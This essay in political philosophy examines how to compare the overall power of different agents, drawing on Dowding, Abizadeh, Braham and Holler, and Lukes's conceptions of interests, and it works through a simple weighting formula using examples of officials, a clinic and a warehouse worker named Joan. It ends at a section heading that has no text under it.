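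Keith Dowding defines a person's power as the probability that they get what they want if they act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other actors' preferences. A person's luck and decisiveness therefore change when others change their minds, but their power stays the same.

Dowding's main example of systematic luck is the position of capitalists in a country with competing political parties. Governments there have to think about the next election, which keeps them from moving to a socialist economy without capitalists needing to intervene. He proposes testing whether capitalists are powerful as well as lucky by asking if they can respond when someone challenges their interests. He also warns against the "blame fallacy" of inferring from some people's powerlessness that others must be stopping them.

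Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians without trying to, because a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how capitalists behave. A lottery winner is lucky, they say, but chance alone can't plausibly explain why outcomes keep matching the interests of the same group. They also point to Scandinavia, where social democratic politics produced a different distribution of income and welfare, as evidence that the distribution of power is a political choice. In their view, calling the beneficiaries lucky treats such choices as fate and takes inequality out of politics.

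Dowding could accept some of this, since he says that systematic luck is closer to fortune or destiny than to simple chance. The Scandinavian comparison shows that people can change how much power capitalists have, but it doesn't show that capitalists prevent such change elsewhere.

Looking at particular outcomes is more useful. Dowding describes property developers as lucky in towns where most residents go along with growth. The developers have considerable power to prevent growth, because much less would get built if they turned against it. But if they couldn't build over the residents' opposition, they get growth through luck rather than power, because it depends on the residents not objecting.

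Lukes and Haglund make a stronger case about people who lack power. Dowding attributes much of these people's weakness to how hard it is for some groups to organise, even when nobody is trying to stop them. Lukes and Haglund reply that powerful people often create or worsen this difficulty, sometimes without any deliberate strategy. In the United States, for example, companies have great leeway to punish workers who try to form a union, face only mild penalties if they break the law when they do, and can usually afford to prolong a dispute until the workers run out of money. Any comparison of overall power should include this ability to obstruct organising, and give it considerable weight because of its effect on workers.

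### Whether agreeing with a majority gives someone power

Abizadeh thinks Barry and Dowding count too much as luck. In his example, a mafia godfather gets what he wants without acting, but he gets it *because* he wants it. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power, which is the power to obtain outcomes one would welcome, but not through one's own intentional actions. He calls it structural power when people have it because of their position in society. For example, gender norms may lead others to defer to men's preferences.

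Abizadeh has also argued that people have more power when others are disposed to act together with them, even if they have no influence over those others. If this is right, a member of a permanent majority has more power than a member of a permanent minority, even though their votes count equally.

In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh argues that the Banzhaf measure of voting power overlooks some votes that help cause an outcome. Suppose that the shareholders Ann, Bob and Cy all vote against a proposal, and it would still fail if any one of them switched. None of them is decisive, so the Banzhaf measure gives none of them credit for defeating it, though together they did. Abizadeh compares them to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Each helps to cause the death, although the victim would have died from the other's shot alone. His own measure gives partial credit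 for such votes by adding up how much each voter contributes to the outcome in each possible pattern of votes, weighted by the probability of that pattern. He says this shows why members of permanent minorities, such as Black Americans and French-speaking Canadians, would have less voting power than others if their votes had only equal formal weight.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, doubt that the measure shows this. They imagine a jurisdiction with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters that regularly votes on whether to maintain white supremacy. Every white voter always votes yes and every Black voter always votes no, so no single vote is ever decisive. If we give partial credit for voting with the winning side, a white voter who votes yes shares the credit with 2,000,000 others, and a Black voter who voted yes would share it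 with 2,000,001. Neither would get any credit for voting no. The two voters therefore have virtually the same power, as long as we hold everyone else's vote fixed.

To find a real difference, we would have to suppose that if one white voter had voted no, the others would have too. Someone might argue that this voter would have voted no only if something in society had turned white voters in general against the proposal. Philosophers call this reasoning "backtracking" because it supposes a different past to explain a different choice in the present.

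Ingham and Kolodny argue that backtracking gives absurd results about power. Suppose Jones prays for rain only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Backtracking lets us reason that if he had prayed on a dry day, it would have been because the newspaper had forecast rain, and so it would probably have rained. But Jones can't make it rain. In another of their examples, a boss threatens to sack anyone who votes to unionise, and nobody does. If one worker had voted for the union, perhaps that would have been because the boss had never made the threat, and everyone else would have voted for it too. But this doesn't show that she had the power to bring in the union with the others' help.

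They also describe a committee of five in which being in the minority can be an advantage. One member usually votes alone against the other four, but sometimes, say 40 per cent of the time, two of the four side with her and her vote is decisive. The two who never side with her are never decisive, because the result would be the same if either of them switched. Even with partial credit for votes that aren't decisive, she has more expected power than they do if the majority splits often enough.

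Ingham and Kolodny seem to be right about this. The Black minority in their first example still has grounds for complaint, because its members live under oppressive policies, never get what they vote for, and belong to a group with less power than white voters have as a group. The argument also doesn't imply that the godfather lacks power. If he came to want something different, his henchmen would sooner or later notice and act differently, and we can see this without imagining a different past. But if one white voter changed his mind in the voting booth, nobody else would vote differently. An agent should therefore get credit for outcomes it could secure, or that others would bring about because it wanted them, but not for happening to want what the majority wants.

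### Preferences in measures of voting power

Specialists in voting power have had a more technical version of this dispute. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argued that a measure of an agent's power should not depend on the agent's own preferences. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that it sometimes should.

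Ann, Bob and Cy's company illustrates the disagreement. In earlier papers, Napel and Widgrén pointed out that in a game like this Ann needs only one of the others, so she can offer either of them almost nothing for their support. Unless Bob and Cy can commit to holding out together, whichever of them she approaches first will accept, since a little is better than nothing. Napel and Widgrén concluded that Bob and Cy are more or less powerless, although the Banzhaf measure gives each of them some power.

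Braham and Holler reply in their article (also the second chapter of Braham's essays) that Bob and Cy are unwilling to refuse Ann's offer but not unable to. They compare this to Robinson Crusoe having a computer with an e-book of *Treasure Island* and a recording of a Wagner opera he hates. He will never play the opera, but it would be absurd to conclude that he can't. If a phobia made it impossible for him to choose the opera, playing it wouldn't be one of his options. They add that ignoring an option because Bob would never choose it confuses power with its exercise. They call their conclusion a "core theorem", though they admit that it isn't a theorem in the formal sense.

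Napel and Widgrén agree that power concerns outcomes and not how much anyone values them, but they want to use preferences to work out which outcomes an agent can bring about, given how others will respond. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan dictator. What he could buy with his oil money depended on what other countries thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. When his aims seemed to change, the American government responded differently, which changed what he could do.

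They also argue that there is no sharp line between being unable and being unwilling. Someone with claustrophobia may never take a lift, and neither may someone determined to get more exercise, and there are many degrees of aversion in between. In their view, measuring how much power an agent has also requires giving more weight to situations that are more likely to arise. They suggest that their critics may have been thinking of a different measure, proposed by Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues in 1999, which does treat a player's average utility as a measure of power. Braham and Holler responded in *Power and Preferences Again* (2005). Schmidtchen and Steunenberg later returned to the 1999 measure in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011). It combines the actors' preferences with the voting rules and the strategies open to them.

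Braham and Holler are right that Bob could refuse Ann, but she would then go to Cy, who would accept. Bob can get so little out of her because of what Cy wants, regardless of what Bob himself wants. Braham and Holler explicitly set aside how other people's preferences affect an agent's power, so Napel and Widgrén's example is less of a challenge to them than it looks. Gaddafi's case is a stronger challenge, because his own preferences change what he can do by changing how others treat him.

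The holder's preferences may also matter, since agents have less power if they must give up more to use it. Suppose two ministers can each stop a dam from being built, one by making a phone call and the other only by resigning. The minister who can phone has more power over the dam. But resigning is a smaller sacrifice for someone who longs to retire, so the other minister's power seems to depend partly on how much she likes her job. A comparison could avoid this by counting the loss of money, time or office, regardless of how much the holder minds it.

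Using preferences to *predict* what people will do is different from using them to *value* what happens. Suppose we want to know whether the night watchman at a chemical works could poison a river by opening a valve. We need to predict how others would react, and their preferences are evidence of that. A colleague who cares about the river might stop him. The watchman's own preferences help us predict whether he will open the valve, and so how much danger the people downstream are in. But if he could open it and poison the river, he has the power to do so even if he never would. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* likewise defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The watchman's preferences do affect some of his other powers. If everyone knows he would never open the valve, he can't use it to extort money from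 the town.

To decide how much weight to give the watchman's power to poison the river, we have to value the outcome by the interests of the people who depend on the river. We can't get that value from any of these predictions. Braham and Holler conclude that power is a value-independent concept, and whether the watchman can open the valve is indeed independent of what we value. Leaving value out also does little harm in the voting games they study, where all the players are deciding the same question, so its importance doesn't affect how they compare. But to compare the watchman with Hana, who can at worst ruin a few careers, we need to judge that poisoning a river matters more than refusing someone a part in a play.

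## Deciding what counts as an interest

Once we know whose interests set the weights, we still have to decide what counts as an interest. On pages 81–82, Lukes describes three ways of understanding people's interests: as their preferences, as the conditions of their welfare, and as their well-being. An outcome's weight can depend on which of these we use.

Suppose Joan packs boxes in a warehouse, in a country where most people get health insurance through their jobs. The owner can end her health cover but can't change her shifts. Her supervisor can move her from days to nights but can't end her cover. Joan says she wouldn't mind losing the cover, since she is rarely ill, but she would hate working nights because she sings in a choir on Thursday evenings. If we consider only how these two abilities affect Joan, who has more power? An inclusion comparison won't help, because neither can do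 what the other can.

### Preferences

The simplest option is to treat Joan's interests as her preferences, leaving out passing whims. Lukes associates this with Jeremy Bentham's view that everyone is the best judge of their own interests. We can find the weights by asking Joan or watching what she chooses. If she would give up £40 a month to stay on day shifts but only £5 to keep her cover, the supervisor's ability gets eight times the weight of the owner's, so the supervisor has more power.

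Lukes calls the preferences that people reveal by buying or voting "overt". He calls others "covert", such as half-formed grievances that people don't voice because the political agenda or the culture excludes them. To find these, an observer has to work out what people would choose if they had options they lack. One of Lukes's examples is Matthew Crenson's study of Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers had to trade clean air against their jobs. They might well have chosen both if they could, though someone who looked only at their behaviour might conclude that they cared little about the air. Joan may likewise be willing to lose her cover only because she expects the owner to cut jobs otherwise.

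We should also correct the weights if Joan has the facts wrong. She may believe that a hospital would treat her for free, then change her mind when she sees what it charges. She may also not mean what she says. The political scientist James Scott, whose work Lukes discusses at length, argued that slaves, serfs and untouchables put on a show of deference for their superiors and voiced their dissent in private. So we would learn more by asking Joan at home than in the owner's office.

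People on low pay could reasonably object to measuring weights in money, because they can't offer as much as richer people for outcomes that matter just as much to them. Asking everyone to rank outcomes would avoid this problem, but a ranking doesn't show how much more one outcome matters than another.

Preferences appeal to many writers because they associate power with achieving goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) calls the capability to attain goals arguably a key aspect of power, and cites the 2026 edition of Lukes's book. But in Lukes's chapter on overall power, attaining one's goals is only part of what counts.

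### Conditions of welfare

We could instead understand Joan's interests as the things people generally need to live lives they would find satisfactory, whatever kind of lives those are. Lukes mentions health, enough food, bodily integrity, shelter, personal security and an unpolluted environment. He also includes John Rawls's "primary goods", Ronald Dworkin's "resources", and the "capabilities" described by Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, meaning what people are really able to do and be. None of these depends on what someone wants, so something that damages Joan's health is against her interests in this sense even if she seeks it.

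We find the weights by estimating how far each outcome would set back these conditions. Suppose Joan has asthma, and doctors expect her to lose an average of one year of good health over her lifetime if she loses her cover. They expect her to lose four months if she works nights, mostly through poor sleep. The owner's ability now gets three times the weight of the supervisor's, which reverses the ranking.

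Medical and economic evidence could change these figures. If Joan's husband has a policy that also covers her, losing her own cover would do her little harm, and she would be right not to mind. A welfare standard therefore doesn't always contradict what people say they want, and their reasons for not wanting something are often good evidence of what they need.

Deciding what belongs on the list and how to compare its items is harder. Rawls's list includes income and wealth, and Lukes asks whether these are interests of all human beings or only of people in some cultures. A monk who has renounced property might reasonably object to a measure that rated his abbot as very powerful for controlling his income. Lukes also mentions fundamentalist Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they believe it violates God's will and would damn them forever. If Joan were one of them, the owner's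 ability to end her cover might make no difference to how she lived, although doctors could estimate the cover's value to most people in her position. Joan could also complain that the list ignores her choir.

### Well-being

On Lukes's remaining conception, Joan's interests are what makes up a worthwhile life, rather than the conditions for having one. Her well-being in this sense can consist in the aims she has organised her life around, or in the desires she endorses when she thinks about them. A smoker who wishes she had no desire to smoke has a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. People can therefore want things that they recognise would make their lives worse.

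To find these weights, we would need to talk with Joan at length about what she has made sacrifices for and what she would regret giving up. Suppose singing has been the centre of her life since she was a girl. Night work would keep her out of the choir for as long as she stayed at the warehouse, but untreated asthma could end her singing for good. By this standard, the supervisor has more power if the asthma is mild, and the owner has more if it is severe. If Joan later gets a job with free evenings and never goes back to the choir, singing probably mattered less to her than we thought.

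Lukes combines two ideas here that can conflict: a person's deepest aims and a life that really is worth living. A woman might devote her life to pleasing a tyrannical husband. If her interests are her deepest aims, then whatever helps her please him is in her interest. Someone who doubts that such a life is worthwhile would disagree, and might give great weight to anything that helped her leave. Lukes acknowledges that philosophers dispute both what makes a life worthwhile and how to settle the question. Anyone whose idea of a good life differs from the observer's could object to the observer's weights.

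### When power shapes what people want

Preferences are the easiest of these standards to apply, and using them gives the most weight to what the people affected think. But the agent who holds power may have influenced what those people want. Lukes's third dimension of power concerns this kind of influence.

A dispute about health cover illustrates the dimensions of power. If the union asks the owner to keep the cover and he refuses and wins, he has shown power in the first dimension, where one side openly prevails over another. If he keeps the matter off the agenda of every meeting, he is using the second dimension, which the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described. In the third dimension, the owner or the culture of the firm has led workers to regard insurance as something for the weak, so they willingly accept its loss and have no grievance to suppress.

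*Must Radicals be Marxists?* (Smith 1981) describes how Lukes originally matched each dimension of power with a conception of interests. The "liberal" conception relates interests to the preferences people reveal when they take part in politics, and the "reformist" one adds preferences that the political system has submerged or concealed. The "radical" conception allows that the system may have produced people's wants, and in such cases relates their interests to what they would want if they were able to choose. Lukes's 2005 list instead groups the liberal and reformist conceptions under preferences, and includes welfare, which doesn't depend on what anyone would choose.

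A test based only on preferences can't detect the third dimension of power. Dahl's test for a ruling elite was whether it regularly got its way on important decisions when other groups wanted something different. If the elite has already persuaded everyone else to want what it wants, there are no such decisions, and the test misses its power.

People's wants can also adjust to their situation without anyone persuading them. The social theorist Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, and compares it to the fable in which a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Sen's example, which Lukes quotes on page 137, comes from a survey in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Women were considerably worse off than men in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers.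 On the more subjective question of "indifferent" health alone, 45.6 per cent of widowers said yes, and no widows did.

Nussbaum describes an Indian woman whose husband beat her and wasted their money, but who had no sense that he was wronging her. Another did heavy labour at a brick kiln that never promoted women or let them learn the skills it taught men, and she thought this was natural. Scott's work suggests that some women who report no grievance may be hiding one, since a widow who depends on her relatives, for example, may have good reason not to complain to a stranger with a questionnaire. But Lukes seems right that Scott hasn't ruled out sincere acceptance, and that a person may resent some parts of her situation and accept others.

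Elster doubted that rulers can deliberately make people resigned to their lot, because he thought people can't produce resignation by trying to, much as trying hard to fall asleep tends to keep someone awake. Lukes replies that Elster gives no good reason to think so, and that power can shape people's desires without anyone intending it to. The dispute matters little for choosing weights. If people stop wanting something because the holder controls it and they have given up hope of getting it, weights based on their preferences will be lower for it, whether or not the holder planned this.

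Weighting by preferences therefore has the perverse result that an agent can lose power by persuading people to care less about what he controls. Suppose a governor decides whether girls in his province can go to secondary school, and a roads board decides which roads get repaired. On a scale from 0 to 10, families rate the importance of schooling at 8 and roads at 4, so the governor has more power than the board. He then pays preachers for ten years to teach that education ruins girls, until families rate schooling at only 1. If we weight by preferences, he has lost seven-eighths of this power and now has less than the roads board. Yet he can still keep every girl in the province out of secondary school, and he has also shown that he can change what people want.

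Adding his ability to change people's wants to the list of what he can do may not fix this. If we weight this ability by the families' preferences too, it may count for very little, because people who now think schooling is harmful don't object to his having changed their minds. Using their earlier preferences would give a more sensible answer, but we would then need a reason to trust those preferences over the later ones, and we can't get that reason from the families' current preferences.

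The governor's refusal to open schools still harms the girls in the province, because they grow up without the education they would need to become nurses or keep accounts. A defender of preferences might compare the governor with the village pharmacist, who lost power when nobody needed insulin any more, and suggest that the governor's refusal no longer harms anyone either. The cases differ because the villagers really had stopped needing insulin.

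Losing a desire sometimes reduces someone else's power. If a woman thinks hard about her life and stops wanting jewellery, the local jeweller loses some power. Stoics and Buddhists recommend training oneself to want less, and Elster counts wants as autonomous if people control how they form them. Whether we should trust someone's preferences therefore depends on how she came to have them.

When the governor lowers people's wants, he also loses the ability to make families obey him by threatening to close the schools, just as the warehouse owner can't make Joan work unpaid overtime by threatening to end her cover. Indifference protects people from threats, and so from "power over" in the narrower sense that requires compliance. But it doesn't protect Joan's health if the owner ends her cover anyway, and the governor no longer needs threats to keep girls out of school.

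### Whether it is paternalistic to override preferences

If we give Joan's health cover a large weight even though she says she doesn't mind losing it, we are claiming to understand her interests better than she does. Critics made several versions of this complaint against Lukes after 1974, and he quotes them (pages 147–149). Colin Hay accused him of reviving the idea of "false consciousness", in which ordinary people are dupes and an academic in an ivory tower can see what is good for them.

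Ted Benton raised a more technical difficulty with the idea that people's real interests are what they would choose if free from someone's power. The observer has to decide which conditions count as free, and these may never have existed. In Joan's case, we might ask what she would want if she had never worked for this owner. But her parents, her church or her previous employer may also have taught her not to fuss about her health. If we imagine her without any of these influences, we may be asking what some other person would want.

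Lukes replies that we can recognise a power to mislead people without claiming to see truths that others can't. That power includes censorship, disinformation and persuading people that a social arrangement is natural when it could be different. Whether someone has misled people, and how successfully, is a matter for investigation. He also says that the third dimension of power is never more than partly effective. John Stuart Mill thought that Victorian men had used the whole force of education to make women willing to submit, but he pointed out that more and more women were well aware of it. Lukes cites the philosopher Susan Bordo's observation that many women who diet or have cosmetic surgery know exactly what pressures they are under. They may be responding sensibly, because their income and happiness can depend on how they look.

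Sometimes we can also observe people after the pressure on them has eased. Nussbaum describes women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference. Lukes counts this as evidence about their interests, as long as nobody else was pressuring the women. We might similarly look at workers like Joan whose cover doesn't depend on their employer. If most of them value it highly, that gives us some reason to doubt her indifference.

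Lukes uses "paternalism" to mean acting against someone's current wants for her own good, and so limiting her freedom, as a seat belt law does. Giving an outcome a large weight doesn't limit anyone's freedom. We can say the owner has a lot of power because he can end Joan's cover, and still think nobody should force her to buy insurance. The charge of condescension is harder to dismiss, since telling someone she is wrong about her own life can be insulting even if it changes nothing else.

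This answers the charge that Lukes's view licenses tyranny, but it doesn't answer Benton's objection, because there may be no single fact about what Joan would choose if she were free. Weighting by welfare avoids this difficulty because we can ask what losing her cover would do to her health without imagining her with a different upbringing. Welfare therefore seems the better measure where there is evidence that the holder has shaped people's wants, and otherwise it seems better to accept what people say about their own interests. Someone still has to decide what counts as welfare, and Lukes thinks that decision involves value judgments.

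### Whether comparisons can avoid value judgments

Lukes argues that deciding what is central to people's lives means taking sides in moral, political and philosophical controversies, so comparing power by its effects on people's interests always requires value judgments (p. 81). His more general claim, that any assessment of overall power requires value judgments, is slightly too strong, because inclusion comparisons don't require them.

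He thinks some views of power are better than others. According to Smith, he holds that we can partly assess rival conceptions by how accurately they describe the world and how much they explain, but that they are also evaluative and "essentially contested". He means that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to apply the concept because they have different values.

Other theorists want a concept of power that an observer can apply without saying what is good for anyone. Max Weber defined domination as the probability that a given group will obey a command with a given content. We can estimate this probability without approving of the command or the person who gives it, but the estimate doesn't show whether the group's obedience matters. An orchestra may be more likely to obey its conductor than soldiers are to obey a general in a losing war, yet hardly anyone would conclude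 that the conductor has more power overall.

Dahl's method also relied on a view about importance. He studied "key" issues, meaning those that affected large numbers of citizens. By this criterion, a decision that slightly inconveniences everyone in a city is a better test of who has power than one that ruins twenty families. Dahl could have replied that this is what he meant by "key", but his critics would then have asked why it is a good way to measure power.

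Lukes mentions that we could end some of these disputes by definition, using "power" only for winning open decisions and "agenda control" for the ability to keep issues off the agenda. He prefers the wider use of "power" because agenda control also affects people's interests. Changing the labels would still leave open whether the owner or the supervisor could do more that matters to Joan.

Choosing a standard is different from applying it. A government that sets a poverty line has to decide what nobody should have to go without. The statisticians who count the households below it can do so accurately even if they think the line is in the wrong place. Similarly, even someone who thinks people worry too much about their health can check whether the owner's ability would deprive Joan of three times as many months of good health as the supervisor's would. Two people who disagree about which standard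 is right can agree that the supervisor has more power judged by Joan's preferences and the owner has more judged by her welfare.

The distinction is less sharp for some standards than for others. To apply the preference standard, we only have to decide which of Joan's wants are settled and well informed. To apply the welfare standard, we may also have to judge how bad asthma is compared with losing a home. And we can hardly apply the idea of a worthwhile life without views about what makes a life worthwhile, so we make value judgments at every step.

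Choosing a standard doesn't always mean taking sides, since people may just have different purposes, as Morriss pointed out. A union organiser who wants to know which manager could cause the most discontent should weight outcomes by what the workers want, and an insurer who wants to know which could cause the most illness should weight them by health. Neither needs a view about how Joan ought to live. Lukes comes close to this position in replying to his critics (p. 148). He says that what counts as a real interest depends on what an observer is trying to explain and by what methods, though the observer has to justify these choices. Someone studying why workers accept capitalism, for example, might count only their material interests.

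But people with the same purpose can still disagree about the standard. Suppose a town appoints two commissioners to report on whether any local employer has too much power. One weights each employer's abilities by what the workers say they want, and the other by the workers' health. Because the town has asked both the same question, they can't reconcile their findings about the warehouse by saying that they answered different ones. They could find out whether the owner has discouraged his workers from caring about their cover, whether Joan understands the risks, and what she says when he isn't listening. If she still doesn't care much about her health, the commissioners will have to make a value judgment about how much it should count.

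## Combining the weighted outcomes into one comparison

Even if the town's two commissioners agreed to weigh everything by the workers' health, they could still disagree about how to combine many weighted outcomes into one verdict. The simplest method is to multiply and add. For each issue, we take its importance weight *w*, which reflects how much it matters which way the issue goes, and the chance *p* that the agent gets its way if it tries. Then:

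overall power = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

This formula is only an illustration, and neither Morriss nor Lukes proposed it. It is useful because using it requires us to state every choice behind a comparison, including some that are hard to defend.

### Permits and a clinic

Suppose official P decides twelve applications a year to extend houses. Nobody can overrule her, so her chance of success is 1 each time. Official Q sits on the health board and can try to close the town's only clinic, with a 0.5 chance of success. Residents give each application a weight of 1 and the clinic a weight of 50.

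| Method | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count, with the closure as one outcome | 12 | 1 |
| Raw count, with the closure as the end of 30 services | 12 | 30 |
| Residents' weights | 12 | 25 |
| The officials' own wants | 12 | 2 |

The two raw counts differ only because we described the closure differently in each. Using residents' weights avoids this problem, as long as we weigh the whole closure first. If residents give losing the clinic a weight of 50, that 50 is split among the thirty services, so Q's total is 25 however finely we divide the closure. If we instead asked residents to rate vaccinations, blood tests and so on one at a time, their answers might add up to 90, and Q would seem more powerful just because we asked more questions.

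The last row weights each outcome by how much it matters to the agent who can bring it about. Each permit gets a weight of 1 for P, and closing the clinic gets only 4 for Q, who mildly wants to tidy up the budget. P then leads by 12 to 2, although Q is as much of a threat to the clinic's patients as before.

The clinic's weight of 50 is uncertain, because residents would probably give a different answer next month and the commissioners might dispute how we asked them. But the ranking doesn't require an exact number. Q leads whenever half the clinic's weight is more than 12, so he leads if the clinic matters more than 24 times as much as a permit. Reporting this threshold is more useful than reporting a score of 25 to 12, because readers can apply their own weights. Q has more power if they think the clinic matters a hundred times as much as a permit, and P does if they think it matters ten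 times as much. Similarly, if the clinic's weight is 50, Q leads as long as his chance of success is above 0.24.

Thresholds also make the comparison harder to rig. Someone who wants P to come out ahead can always choose weights that produce that result, but they would have to say openly that the town's only clinic matters no more than 24 house extensions.

### What the chance of success leaves out

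The formula treats an even chance of closing the clinic as equivalent to certain control over something half as important. One might doubt that an even chance counts as power. Braham defines power as the ability to force an outcome, and taken strictly, this definition would reduce Q's total to zero, since he can't force the closure. But it would also reduce P's total to zero if a court occasionally overturned her decisions, and hardly anybody can force an outcome regardless of what others do.

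We could instead set a threshold. Braham describes a measure of a person's freedom to do something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes that we could choose a value above which the person counts as having that freedom. If we set such a threshold for power at 0.6, Q's total would jump from 0 to 50 when his chance rose from 0.59 to 0.61. Multiplying by the chance avoids such jumps.

We also need to know where the 0.5 comes from. Perhaps the health board has a new chair each year, and half of the likely chairs would back Q. Then 0.5 describes his ability across a range of circumstances. His total for this year alone is 50 if the current chair supports him, because he can close the clinic now, and 0 if the chair opposes him. As with the lists of outcomes, the right figure depends on the purpose of the comparison.

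The chance must also reflect what Q contributes. If the clinic had an even chance of closing regardless of what he did, he would score 25 without affecting the outcome. So *p* should be the increase in the chance of success if the agent tries, which Barry calls decisiveness. The owner of Goldman's rain machine still has power under this definition, provided we consider more than one morning. Averaged over wet and dry days, she makes a large difference to whether it rains, whereas Q would make no difference to the clinic on any day.

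Some agents can change a great deal without being able to control how. Abizadeh discusses a prime minister who can't reliably predict what any of her options will lead to, and he thinks it absurd to conclude that her office gives her no power over what follows. If she can't tell whether a tax cut will cause a boom or a slump, trying for a boom hardly improves her chance of getting one, so the formula assigns her almost no power. Because the formula measures control, it understates the power of anyone whose decisions have large, unpredictable effects, even though those effects matter to people whose savings depend on the prime minister.

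### Outcomes that exclude one another

Suppose Q could instead block a new bridge, which has a weight of 40, again with a chance of 0.5. The council will hear only one motion from him a year, so he can't do both. The formula gives 25 for the clinic and 20 for the bridge, or 45 in all. This overstates his power, because nothing he can do has an expected effect of 45.

To avoid counting Q's single motion twice, we can total the value of each whole plan, rather than of separate outcomes, and use each agent's highest total. P can decide all twelve permits, so her best plan is worth 12. Q's best plan is to try to close the clinic, which is worth 25. If the council let him try the bridge after failing with the clinic, he would have an even chance of closing the clinic and, if he failed, an even chance of blocking the bridge. This plan would be worth 25 + (0.5 × 20) = 35.

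Using the best plan has its own defect, since it can miss a gain in power. When Q gains the option of blocking the bridge instead, his best plan is still worth 25. Yet he can now do everything he could before and more, so an inclusion comparison shows that his power has grown. We might therefore treat 25 as the least his power could be and 45 as the most. Both are above 12, so he has more power than P either way. If P decided thirty permits, we would need to know more about how much it is worth merely to have an alternative.

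The answer depends partly on how Q uses his alternatives. He has to choose between them if he wants to carry one out, but if he only wants to make threats, he can frighten the clinic's patients and the commuters at the same time, and if both groups give in, he never has to choose. The figure of 45 may therefore be more accurate as a measure of power over others.

Adding weights can give the wrong total even when an agent can do both things. If the bridge leads to a hospital in the next town, losing both the bridge and the clinic would be much worse for residents than the sum of their weights, 90, implies. If people mainly use the bridge to get to the clinic, losing both would be less bad than 90 implies, since the bridge is little use once the clinic closes. The formula assumes that how much each issue matters doesn't depend on what happens on the others. When this is false, we should weigh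 the combination as a whole, just as we weighed the clinic before dividing it into services.

### Costs and time

So far, P and Q have given up nothing by using their power. Some proposals measured power by the changes one person can cause in another's behaviour. Harsanyi (1962) responded to them in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*. He added opportunity costs to the measure, meaning what someone gives up by using a resource for one thing rather than another. The philosopher David Braybrooke criticised Goldman's theory over the relation between power and cost, and Goldman (1974) replied in *Power, time, and cost*.

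It isn't obvious where the formula should count what an agent would lose by using his power. Suppose Q would lose his seat on the board if he closed the clinic, and he gives that loss a weight of 30. If we subtracted 30 from the clinic's weight, leaving 20, Q's total would fall from 25 to 10, which is less than P's. But the patients would lose just as much if the clinic closed. Q's attachment to his seat helps the patients by making him less likely to close the clinic, but it doesn't reduce what he can do to them.

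An agent does have less power when pursuing one outcome uses up resources it needs for other purposes. Say Q can call in ten favours, and needs eight to pursue the clinic and seven to pursue the bridge. He can pursue only one of them, so his best plan is worth 25. If each took only five favours, he could pursue both, and his best plan would be worth 45, even with the same weights and chances of success. We can therefore treat the use of resources in the same way as outcomes that exclude one another, by asking what the agent could achieve in total with the resources it has.

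This also explains why the minister who could stop a dam only by resigning had less power than the one who could stop it by phone. Resigning means giving up everything else her office lets her do, so her total includes either stopping the dam or her other powers, while the other minister's total includes both.

If closing the clinic would only make Q ashamed, he could still do everything else he can do now. Braham distinguishes between being unwilling and being unable, and by that distinction the shame shouldn't reduce Q's total, as long as he could overcome it.

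Braybrooke also criticised what Goldman's theory implied about time. Goldman relates that, under his theory, Richard Nixon already had the power in 1940 to nominate Warren Burger as Chief Justice in 1970, and a boy who was twelve when Goldman was writing might have had the power to hit the first home run of the 1990 season. Braybrooke thought that Nixon and the boy might have the ability to *acquire* these powers but didn't have them yet. Using chances makes this disagreement less important. Nobody in 1940 would have given Nixon, then a young lawyer, much chance of choosing a Chief Justice thirty years later, so the formula would add almost nothing to his total for 1940, whether or not we say he had the power.

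The length of the period we compare matters more. Over ten years, P decides 120 permits. Q can try to close the clinic every year, so he will almost certainly succeed at some point, but he can close it only once. If the weight of 50 covers a permanent closure, P now leads by 120 to about 50. If it covers only one year without a clinic, an early closure counts for 50 in each remaining year, and Q's total is about 450. So before comparing two agents, we need to fix a period and make sure every weight covers all of it.

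### Harm and benefit

Lukes sees no reason to assume, as many writers do, that power consists in acting against other people's interests. He points out that powerful people sometimes advance the interests of others, and that the use of power can even benefit everyone, though usually not equally. He cites Thomas Wartenberg's study of power that increases what other people can do, as when someone teaches an apprentice or brings up a child. A measure that included only harm would leave out this kind of power.

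Lukes then asks, on page 83, whether someone has more power if he can either favour or disfavour another person's interests, and how to weigh one ability against the other. We can answer the first part. Suppose Q could either close the clinic, a loss of 50 to residents, or extend its opening hours, a gain of 20 to them. For simplicity, assume he would succeed at either. He has more power than if he could only close the clinic, because he can still close it and can also extend its hours.

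This rules out subtracting benefit from harm, which would give Q a total of 30 and imply that he *loses* power by becoming able to help people. It also rules out counting only the larger effect, because the longer opening hours would then add nothing. A better measure is the distance between the worst and the best he can do, which is 70.

It is harder to compare Q with someone who can only do harm. For example, a factory owner might be able to harm residents by 60 by polluting the town's water, but have no way to help them. Q has more power if we measure the distance between the worst and best outcomes (70 to 60), but the factory owner has more if we consider only harm (60 to 50). The purpose of the comparison can sometimes determine which measure to use. A committee that wants to protect the town from abuse should care most about the worst each of them could do. A charity looking for a patron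 should care about benefits, which the factory owner can't provide.

It is not clear that harm should always count for more than an equally important benefit when comparing power. Suppose a neighbouring town has no clinic, and an official there has an even chance of opening one that would be worth 50 to its residents. The formula gives her 25, the same as Q. People who have arranged their lives around a clinic may well suffer more from losing it than people elsewhere suffer from never having had one, but then the loss should have a weight above 50. If the weight is still 50 after including everything that losing the clinic does to people, both officials could change people's lives equally. Taking a clinic away may well be morally worse than providing one, but that is a judgment about the act rather than the official's power.

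### Many people affected slightly, or a few affected deeply

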